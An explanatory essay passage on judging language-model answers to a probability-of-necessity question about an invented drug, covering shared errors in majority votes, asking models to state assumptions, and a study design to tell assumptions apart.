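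A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best single model. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. High confidence doesn't rule out shared errors. In a small comparison on 46 science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic shared some of their confident errors.

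If five models all put PN at 0.30 for the invented drug, the most likely explanation may be that they all assumed choosers' outcomes with and without the drug are independent. Their agreement would then be no stronger evidence for 0.30 than one model's answer. Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples, but this again requires questions with known answers.

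Disagreement can be more informative. If two models receive the same data and one answers 0.23 while the other answers 0.32, they must have made different assumptions beyond the data, unless one of them made a mistake. The examiner can then ask each what it assumed.

### Asking for the assumption

An answer that includes its assumption is much easier to mark, because the assumption often implies an exact number. Here are three assumptions about the people who chose the invented drug:

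| Assumption about choosers | PN |
|---|---|
| The drug harmed none of them | 0.222 |
| Their outcomes with and without it are independent | 0.300 |
| Everyone who stayed ill would have recovered without it | 0.333 |

If a system answers 0.30 and says it assumed the drug harms nobody, it fails, although 0.30 is inside the interval. If it answers 0.286 and says it assumed choosers and decliners respond alike, the grader can cite the data that refute this assumption. A system that is biased towards one party would have to defend an assumption that favours that party, and use the same assumption when it favours the other party.

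Better marking cannot show which row of the table is true, but a new study might if the illness can come back. Researchers could ask the 900 choosers who recovered to go without the drug the next time they fell ill. If 630 of them recovered anyway, PN would be 30%, provided that each person would respond the same way both times and that the first course of treatment had no lasting effect. For an illness that people get only once, the choice between the rows has to rest on what doctors know about how the drug works.
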